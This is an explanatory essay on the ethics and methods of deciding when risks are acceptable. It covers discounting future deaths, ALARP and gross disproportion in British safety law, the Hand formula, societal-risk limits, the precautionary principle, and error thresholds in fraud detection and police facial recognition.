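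The remaining reasons to give future harms less weight are impatience and risk. A person may prefer to have their own pleasures sooner, but that preference does not make someone else's later death less bad. For a utilitarian, neither the date nor the place of a death affects how bad it is. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, also argued that it is indefensible to use impatience to justify large, irreversible losses for future generations. Risk is a better reason, because a future harm may never happen, but that uncertainty belongs in the estimate of the harm's probability.

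In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin set out a well-known argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money. Suppose £1 million saves one life today. Invested at 3%, it would save 1.03 lives next year, if the price of saving a life stays the same. An analyst who does not discount lives should therefore wait a year, and next year should wait again, so nobody is ever saved. This is a problem for a fund that can choose when to spend its money. It has less force for an engineer whose design will kill someone in 2076, because nobody has set up a fund for the victims. Discounting their deaths at the return on investments applies the Kaldor-Hicks test to people who are not yet born, because it relies on compensation that present people could pay them but usually won't.

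### Long-lived systems and waste

Many older computers store time as a 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, which will overflow in January 2038. Suppose a company sells controllers for water pumps that have this fault. Replacing the clock software now would cost $1.5 million, and emergency repairs in eleven years would cost $2.5 million. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the later bill is worth $1.8 million today, so the company should fix the fault now. At 7% it is worth $1.2 million, and waiting is cheaper.

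If there is also a 3% chance that the fault kills someone in 2038, that risk is worth $426,000 at $14.2 million per death. If the company discounts money at 7% but does not discount the death, waiting costs $1.61 million and the company should fix the fault now. If it discounts the death at 7% as well, waiting costs $1.39 million and is the cheaper choice. Engineers who agree on every cost and probability could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about whether to discount the death.

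Discounting gives absurd results for radioactive waste. Suppose a waste store will leak in 300 years and kill 1,000 people unless its builders add a better seal. The seal is worth $14.2 billion without discounting, $2 million at a discount rate of 3%, and about $22 at 7%. There may be legitimate reasons to count fewer than 1,000 deaths. Perhaps nobody will live there, or doctors will be able to cure the cancers. But even a 90% chance that the leak harms nobody leaves 100 expected deaths, whereas discounting at 3% treats all 1,000 deaths as equivalent to about a seventh of one death today.

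Britain uses lower rates for distant years because nobody knows what the right rate will be. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average of the two discount factors over 200 years matches a constant rate of about 1.35%, rather than the 3% average of the two rates, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing by then. Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125.

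Beyond that, they would not use a standard discount rate, because small errors in the rate compound into huge ones. They want officials to analyse the effects on well-being directly, and they single out nuclear decommissioning as a case for special treatment. For projects that affect later generations, they would also have officials report the undiscounted effects in each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. The report on the waste store would then list "1,000 deaths in year 300", which is harder to overlook than a discounted value of $22.

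### The separateness of persons

Weights and discount rates change how much each gain or loss counts, but the analyst still adds them up. The philosopher John Rawls objected to the adding itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observed that it is rational for one person to accept a loss now for a greater gain later, as people do when they go to the dentist. Utilitarianism extends this reasoning to society, where one person may get the pain and another the benefit. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

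The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* applies the objection to expected values. An expected-value calculation makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own benefit and imposing it on someone else for that same benefit. For example, it gives the same result whether an inventor rides an untested scooter or sends a courier out on it.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes that one technical meaning of "risk" is the statistical expectation of unwanted events. An analyst who uses the word this way gets a single number that leaves out who is in danger. Hansson proposes starting instead from each person's right not to be exposed to danger by others. This right cannot be absolute, since every driver endangers pedestrians and a ban on all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. It is overridden when the exposure is part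 of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Road traffic can meet Hansson's condition, because most people both create and face its risks, and most of them benefit. A factory that endangers neighbours who get nothing from it cannot, however large its total benefit. The condition's weakness is that it depends on how broadly "system" is defined. The factory's owner can say that the neighbours benefit from living in an industrial economy. If that is enough, nearly every risk meets the condition, whereas almost none would if the system were a single delivery lorry. Still, the condition is useful because it requires the owner to show what these particular neighbours gain.

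Utilitarians have good answers to some of this. Fear and resentment are losses too, so a society that sacrifices a few people for the many loses more than the first calculation suggests. Refusing a project can also lead to deaths, and the people who die are separate persons too. That answer is strong when lives are at stake on both sides, but much weaker when the gain is a small saving for each of a million customers.

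Losses may also even out over many projects. Suppose each of 100 projects gives £3 to each person in half the population and takes £2 from each person in the other half, with chance deciding who is in which half each time. By the end, the average person is £50 ahead, and only about 2% of people have lost money. Almost everyone would therefore gain by accepting the Kaldor-Hicks test in advance, even without compensation for any single project. But if the same half loses every time, each person in it ends up £200 down, even though the total net gain is the same.

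### When the same people always lose

A hypothetical city has a million people, divided equally among 50 districts. Over several decades it builds 50 plants, such as incinerators and chemical depots. Each plant saves every city resident $50 and exposes the 20,000 people in its district to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

| | One plant in each district | All 50 plants in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
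| Total gain, at $14.2 million per death | $1.08 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Result for each person in a district with plants | +$1,080 | −$68,500 |
| Result for each person elsewhere | Nobody lives elsewhere | +$2,500 |

The two plans have the same total. If land in one district were slightly cheaper, putting everything there would give the better total. The hope that losses will even out does not solve the problem, because under the second plan they never do. Distributional weights do not solve it either. If the people in that district are poor, their deaths already count the same as anyone else's, and their $2,500 in savings counts for more, so weighting makes the plan look slightly better for them.

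Fear and resentment could change the result, but only if they counted as a loss of more than $54,000 for each person in the district. They might, if people know that they face a 1 in 200 risk of death so that others can have cheaper services. If the city hides the risk, people are less afraid, so secrecy improves the total until someone finds out. Resentment is also easiest to miss where people have given up complaining. In 1984 Cerrell Associates, a consulting firm, advised California's waste board that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to resist a waste incinerator. An analyst who measures resentment by protests and lawsuits will therefore find the least resentment in the places that planners already prefer.

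Hansson's condition rules out the second plan unless the city compensates the district. Full compensation would cost $1.37 billion and still leave everyone else about $1,100 ahead. The true cost is probably higher, since the rate of $14.2 million per death applies to small risks, and 1 in 200 is not small. The city could also limit the risk to any one person. A rule utilitarian might support either policy because officials who can always send the next plant to the same district have little reason to look for a safer design. But on this argument, the unfairness is wrong only because of how it affects officials, which is not what the district's residents would object to.

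Reading the analyses one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each of the 50 would correctly show two expected deaths and a net gain of $21.6 million. To see which districts keep losing, the city would need a running total of gains and losses for each one.

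## Rules for deciding when a risk is acceptable

The simplest rule is to accept a risk if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs and, if several options pass, to choose the one with the largest surplus. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test applied to expected values, and it puts no limit on how much danger any one person may face. Courts and regulators use several other rules, some of which set such limits or favour safety when costs and benefits are close.

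### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a rule similar to the net-benefit rule, which comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a pier in New York harbour when two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly. The barge and five others drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank.

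In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that a barge will break loose (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if:

B < P × L

Suppose an attendant costs $10 a day and would remove a daily risk of 1 in 2,000 of losing $40,000. The expected daily loss, P × L, is $20, which is more than the attendant's wage, so the owner should pay for the attendant. These numbers are invented, and Hand did not put any into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, in a crowded harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges.

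P × L should include only the harm that the precaution would have prevented, as the court's division of the damages illustrates. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from drifting, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest. The owner was therefore compensated in full for the collision damage, but for only two thirds of the damage from the sinking.

Engineers usually choose between degrees of precaution, so they need to compare the extra cost of each step with the extra harm it prevents. If a $100 machine guard prevents $500 of expected injuries and a $300 guard prevents $550, the $300 guard is worth its cost compared with no guard. But compared with the $100 guard, it costs $200 more and prevents only $50 more harm.

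### ALARP

British safety law favours the person at risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Regulators call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, contrasts it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, the employer must adopt the measure unless it can show gross disproportion. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

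Most decisions need no calculation, because HSE expects companies to follow established good practice. For the rest, the regulator sorts risks into bands. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the British pipeline operators' association, gives the limits:

| Yearly risk of death | Status |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable, other than for exceptional reasons |
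| Between the upper and lower limits | Tolerable only if the company has taken every reasonably practicable measure |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action |

A company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk in the top band, according to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views. In the nuclear industry, at least, a lack of money does not justify leaving out a measure either, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether a company can afford it.

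The disproportion factor is the ratio of costs to benefits above which the costs count as grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The pipeline operators' association recommends 10 to members that have not set their own figure.

The association's guide applies this to two stretches of gas pipeline, using fictional costs and accident rates. It values preventing a death at £2.5 million. Extra patrols along the suburban stretch would cost £2,700 and prevent 0.000264 expected deaths a year, which is worth £660.

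| Measure | Cost per year | Safety benefit per year | Net benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb: extra patrols | £2,700 | £660 | −£2,040 | 4.1 |
| Suburb: protective slabs | £3,125 | £910 | −£2,215 | 3.4 |
| Countryside: protective slabs | £9,375 | £925 | −£8,450 | 10.1 |
| Countryside: thicker pipe | £25,000 | £1,000 | −£24,000 | 24.9 |

If it considered only net benefit, the operator would reject all four measures. With a factor of 10, it has to act in the suburb and can refuse the thicker pipe, while the countryside slabs are borderline.

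The suburban operator should then compare the two measures. Slabs cost only £425 a year more than patrols and add £250 of benefit, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1.7, so they are the better choice. Once installed, the slabs leave much less risk for patrols to remove. If patrols cut the remaining risk by the same 60%, they would add about £115 of benefit for £2,700, and the operator could refuse them.

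The operator pays £375,000 for the countryside slabs at the start, but the guide spreads this cost over 40 years. Discounting the safety benefits at HSE's effective rate of 1.5% a year would raise the ratio of cost to benefit from 10.1 to about 13.6, which would settle the borderline case.

### Is gross disproportion defensible?

A factor of 10 can require a company to spend £25 million to prevent one death, even though the same money might save more people elsewhere. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* similarly argues for using consistent values across government and limiting measures whose benefits do not justify their costs. The argument is strong for a government with a fixed safety budget but weaker for a pipeline company, which will probably not spend its savings on preventing deaths elsewhere.

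The factor also makes up for a low British value of life. The US transport department's value of $14.2 million is roughly four times £2.5 million at recent exchange rates, so the suburban patrols, at £10.2 million per death prevented, would come close to breaking even in an American cost-benefit analysis. The factor also allows for uncertainty, since some inputs could be wrong by three times or more. But multiplying by ten is a crude remedy for either problem. It would be clearer to raise the value of preventing a death and to publish a range for the uncertain inputs.

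Britain is now reconsidering the gross disproportion test for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet" that forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One target for public exposure to radiation from nuclear sites is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1% of the 2.6 that the average person in the UK receives from all sources. According to Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), the taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. Nail adds that the test was criticised in the UK's highest court in 2011.

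In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have an expert panel clarify by June which nuclear risks are tolerable. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex oppose the reforms. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reforms rest on assumption and downplay safety risks.

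### Limits for one person and for one accident

A limit on individual risk addresses the problem of the same people always losing. In the earlier example, a city put 50 plants in one district, and each plant gave residents a 1 in 10,000 risk of death over 40 years, or 1 in 400,000 a year. That risk is tolerable if the operator has done what is reasonably practicable, so a regulator who checks one plant at a time would approve all 50. Together, however, the plants impose a risk of 1 in 8,000 a year, which is above the British limit for the public.

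The average person in Britain has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying on the roads each year, which is 25 times the "broadly acceptable" level. But a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people face that risk. A product with a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million would be well within the lowest band, yet it would kill 50 people a year if 100 million people used it. A utilitarian would still want to know whether a cheap change could prevent those deaths.

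Individual limits also do not distinguish many small accidents from one large one. In the draft checklist's example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £8,200, or up to £82,000 if that value is multiplied by a factor of 10. Many people would expect a company to spend more than that to prevent a disaster.

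Regulators therefore also set limits on societal risk, which they plot as an FN curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The Netherlands long used a stricter guideline for industrial sites, although local authorities could depart from it if they gave reasons:

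F ≤ 0.001 ÷ N²

| Deaths in the accident | Highest frequency | Expected deaths per year at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | Once in 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | Once in a billion years | 0.000001 |

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. If the guideline divided by N instead of N², the last column would be constant and every death would count equally.

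A utilitarian can justify giving some extra weight to large accidents, because 100 deaths in one place can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and frighten people into more dangerous choices. HSE (2025) cites the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed about 30 people and led to a public inquiry and major costs for the regulator. HSE considers these wider effects when it writes its rules, but not when it assesses whether a particular company has done enough.

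Squaring the number of deaths is much harder to defend. It makes an accident that kills 100 people 10,000 times as bad as one that kills one person. At £2.5 million per death, the large accident would have to do £25 billion of harm, of which the deaths account for only £250 million. A few accidents cause losses on that scale, but the number of deaths is a poor predictor of which ones will. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but did enormous damage to the American nuclear industry. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff made this objection in 1984, arguing that an accident's wider impact depends largely on what people think it reveals about future danger. An analyst who expects such wider effects should estimate them for the specific accident.

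British practice is less strict than the Dutch formula. For major chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy under which HSE does not enforce risk reduction where the risk is purely societal, but companies should voluntarily adopt measures of low or reasonable cost.

### Medical devices

Regulators of medical devices use risk-benefit analysis. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They should first remove hazards through design, then add protection such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient.

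The stopping point therefore differs from ALARP's. A pump maker could add an alarm for every possible blockage, but nurses who hear constant false alarms may start to ignore them. The manufacturer should stop adding alarms when the next one would do patients more harm than good, even if it costs almost nothing. High cost, however, does not excuse the manufacturer from making an improvement. Taken literally, this rule could make a useful device too expensive for hospitals, and the comparison of harm and benefit would not count the patients who then go without it.

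The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. It considers how serious the patient's condition is, what other treatments exist and how much risk patients are willing to take. It may therefore accept a death rate for an artificial heart that it would reject for a contact lens.

In 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking nerve signals between the stomach and the brain, although its trial had missed its main target. Patients with the working device were supposed to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, but the difference was 8.5. The agency also considered a survey it had sponsored, which found that some patients would accept the risks of such an implant for that much weight loss. This was a reasonable use of a survey,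 because the people who took the risk would also get the benefit and, unlike people who live beside a pipeline, could refuse the risk.

### What people accept, and what they say they accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much it matters whether people choose a risk. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit through trial and error, so that accident statistics would reveal it. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit of each activity, measured by what people spent on it or what it added to their income. People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing or flying a private plane, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

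The thousand-fold difference partly depends on the unit used to measure risk. Suppose skiing and living near a power station each carry a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Someone who skis for 50 hours a year faces a risk of 1 in 5 million per hour, while someone who lives near the power station all year round faces about 1 in 880 million. The skier's risk looks 175 times higher per hour, although the two risks are the same over the year.

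Starr's assumption is also doubtful. As with pay for dangerous jobs, people may not know about a risk or may be unable to avoid it. An analyst who treats their exposure as acceptance bases a safety standard on past neglect.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and to state what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought that most of the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They also saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits.

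The level of risk that participants called acceptable rose with the benefit and was higher for voluntary risks, as Starr had found. They also accepted more risk when it was familiar, controllable or well understood. The 76 participants, all members of a civic organisation, do not represent the public, but the study is good evidence against using accident statistics alone to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

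A utilitarian does not need to count an involuntary death as a thousand times worse than a voluntary one. Skiers choose the risk because skiing is worth it to them, whereas people living near a power station may get very little in return for theirs. Much of the difference should therefore be accounted for by counting the benefits people receive and any distress they feel at having no choice.

### When nobody knows the probability

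All of these rules need an estimate of how likely the harm is. The precautionary principle is meant for cases with no good estimate and a potentially catastrophic outcome. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The pipeline operators' guide has a similar rule for cases where the benefit of a safety measure is too uncertain to calculate.

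Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. A related rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited form of maximin that applies when there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-maker has little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster.

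The drug thalidomide roughly fits these conditions. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it as a sedative because the evidence that it was safe was too weak. Nobody could have calculated the probability that it would cause severe birth defects, as it did in about 10,000 children in other countries. American patients lost little by waiting, because they could take other sedatives.

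Precaution is harder to defend when waiting also kills people. Suppose a new water treatment would save 100 lives a year for 20 years, but chemists can't rule out that it would eventually poison and kill 20,000 people. Under maximin, the water company should reject the treatment and let 2,000 people die, even if the chance of poisoning is one in a billion. By expected value, the company should reject it only if the chance is above 10%. The company may not know the probability, but it can ask whether the evidence suggests a chance above or below 10%.

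If the treatment could instead kill 20 million people, the break-even probability would be 1 in 10,000. Few chemists could honestly say that the risk was lower than that, so expected value would usually also favour rejecting the treatment. Expected value can therefore justify considerable caution about large catastrophes without a separate principle. But anyone can imagine a still worse catastrophe, and a probability as low as one in a billion is often little more than a guess. One response is to set limits on something easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI developers rely mainly on limits to what a model can do.

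The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. He argues that people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less heating in cold weather, and that this killed more people than the accident itself.

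The same problem affects decisions about new reactors. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in England, should produce about 12 terawatt-hours a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce estimates that generating that much electricity from gas would emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon. Burning gas also damages people's health. Regulators could not consider these harms in individual decisions, so a safety upgrade that delayed the reactor by a year would seem to harm nobody. The UK government plans to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, economic growth and national security. The regulator could then count some of the harm from delay, but it would also have more reasons to accept a risk to people living near the reactor.

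## Choosing error thresholds in software that flags people or content

Regulators usually assess one pipeline or medical device at a time, but software that blocks card payments, bans accounts or suggests suspects to the police makes millions of similar decisions under a rule that someone set in advance. Such software is usually a classifier, which estimates how likely a case is to be what its operator is looking for, such as fraud, and acts if the estimate is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives, where the software acts when it should not, but more false negatives, where it fails to act when it should. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a cost-benefit judgement, often without noticing.

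### The threshold formula

Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. Let C(FP) be the cost of blocking an honest payment and C(FN) the cost of letting a fraudulent one through, each compared with the correct decision. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP), and not blocking has an expected cost of p × C(FN). Blocking is better when:

(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN), so p > C(FP) ÷ [C(FP) + C(FN)]

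Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that the costs can be wasted time or illness as well as money. Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which implies a threshold of 50%, so an engineer who keeps that default treats the two errors as equally bad.

In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a card payment earns 2% of it if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a $10 payment, a wrongful refusal costs $20.20 compared with approval and a missed fraud costs $30 compared with refusal, so the bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%. For a $1,000 payment, the costs are $40 and $1,020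 and the threshold falls to 3.8%, so the bank should refuse the payment even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate.

A single threshold for all payments would therefore be wrong for most of them. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the remedy of calculating a separate threshold for each case. This is easy when the cost of an error depends on the size of a payment, but harder when it depends on a person's circumstances, which the software may have no data on.

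### What a 95% threshold implies

Anyone who knows the threshold t can also use the formula to work out how bad a false positive was judged to be relative to a false negative, because C(FP) ÷ C(FN) = t ÷ (1 − t).

| Threshold | Implied judgement |
|---|---|
| 10% | A missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 50% | The two errors are equally bad |
| 95% | A false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed case |
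| 99% | A false alarm is 99 times as bad as a missed case |

Meta's rule of banning advertisers only at a 95% probability of fraud thus implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. Advertising revenue and fines alone cannot explain that ratio, because the revenue Meta keeps when it misses a fraudster exceeds the fines it expects. Elkan shows that when a mistake has a better outcome for the decision-maker than the correct decision, the best policy is to treat every case the same way, which here would mean never banning anyone. Meta does ban some advertisers, so it must also count something else, such as its reputation.

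The harm to honest advertisers could justify the ratio in some cases. Suppose a suspect plans to spend $10,000 on ads. If victims lose at least what the scammer spends, a wrongful ban would have to do at least $190,000 of harm to justify a 95% threshold. A ban might do that much harm to a shop that finds all its customers on Instagram and cannot get Meta to hear its appeal. But if a typical wrongful ban does $10,000 of harm, the threshold should be at most 50%. Faster appeals would reduce the harm of a wrongful ban and lower the threshold further.

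Milder measures justify much lower thresholds. An identity check might cost $50 in staff time and inconvenience and prevent 29% of a scammer's harm, matching the largest fall in scam ads that Meta found in its tests. Checking a scammer would then prevent $2,900 of losses, so Meta should ask for identification whenever the probability of fraud is above about 1.7%.

Meta was also more lenient with large accounts. According to the Reuters articles collected by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large accounts run more ads and so collect more mistaken strikes, which may explain part of the gap. But a large account also does more harm if it is fraudulent. If the harm from blocking an honest account and the harm from missing a fraudulent one both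 grow in proportion to spending, their ratio stays the same, and so should the threshold.

### Decision curve analysis

Doctors face the same choice when a test suggests a patient may be ill. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to judge whether a test or model is worth using when people disagree about the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg explain it using prostate biopsies in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019). A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

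Net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10%, this factor is one ninth, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a dangerous cancer. The model's results are invented.

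| Threshold | Cancers the model finds | Unnecessary biopsies with the model | Net benefit per 1,000: model | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 630 | 85 | 82 | 0 |
| 5% | 92 | 450 | 68 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 | 270 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50 | 90 | 28 | −125 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, using the model is as good as finding 50 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, it misses 20 cancers and avoids 630 unnecessary biopsies. The missed cancers count as much as 180 unnecessary biopsies, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 450 biopsies without missing any cancers. At a 2% threshold the model barely helps, so a patient who is very worried about cancer might as well go straight to a biopsy.

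Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. Doctors then don't need to agree on one threshold, only on which thresholds are reasonable. The range depends on the treatment. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevents a fifth, the two are equal at a 5% risk.

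*Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* applied the method to a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil surgery. Doctors might monitor a patient more closely if the predicted risk is high. The researchers first adjusted the model's probabilities to match how often patients bled, then calculated net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. They chose thresholds above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

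The lower limit is questionable, because the usual rate of bleeding does not determine how bad it is to miss a case. A 5% threshold implies that a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as unnecessary monitoring. If monitoring means one extra phone call, a patient could reasonably put the ratio at 100, which gives a threshold of about 1%. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, used a wider range of 5% to 50% and combined the net benefits into one total. That total gives 50% as much weight as 5%, even if no doctor would use a 50% threshold.

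A classifier can also be worse than doing nothing. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested software that flags malicious edits, under different assumptions about how much worse it is to flag a good edit than to miss a malicious one. When a wrongful flag was assumed to be more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold was 100%, so the software was no longer useful for telling good edits from bad.

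### Why rare targets produce false alarms

When few people are guilty, even a very accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. In a test reported by Computer Weekly, facial recognition software at one setting falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces. If 60,000 people pass a camera with that error rate, about ten innocent people set off an alert. If two wanted people are in the crowd and the software recognises both, ten of the twelve alerts are false.

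An alert then has about a 17% chance of being right. That justifies a second look by an officer if missing a suspect is more than five times as bad as looking needlessly, but it is far too low to justify an arrest.

Even when targets are rare, most alerts can be correct if false matches are rarer still. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, 2,067 of 2,077 live facial recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, or about one passer-by in 330,000, which implies that about one in 1,600 set off a correct alert. Shorter watchlists can make false matches rarer. In the test above, cutting the list to 1,000 faces reduced the rate to one in 60,000.

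A low error rate per face scanned is a poor guide to how far to trust an alert. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) cites a trial in Western Australia that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error per 153,000 faces. But if the only correct alerts were one for each arrest, about 7% of alerts were wrong. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

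### When a score is not a probability

The threshold formula assumes that the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% turn out to be fraud. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank cases are not enough. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions are all divided by ten. It still ranks patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk is 4% and probably refuse a biopsy.

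Miscalibration often comes from the training data. Because real fraud is rare, engineers may train a fraud detector on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the resulting overestimates, assuming that only the proportion of fraud differs between training and use. If one in 1,000 real payments is fraudulent, a payment that the uncorrected detector rates as 99% likely to be fraud has only about a 9% chance of being fraud. A company that bans customers at an uncorrected score of 95% could be banning mostly honest people.

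### Facial recognition in the British police

British police also use facial recognition to compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody images. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software returns similarity scores, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a match.

National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how the threshold affected errors, using photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images:

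| Similarity threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The false-match columns show how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. Raising it to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

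A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision the next month because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

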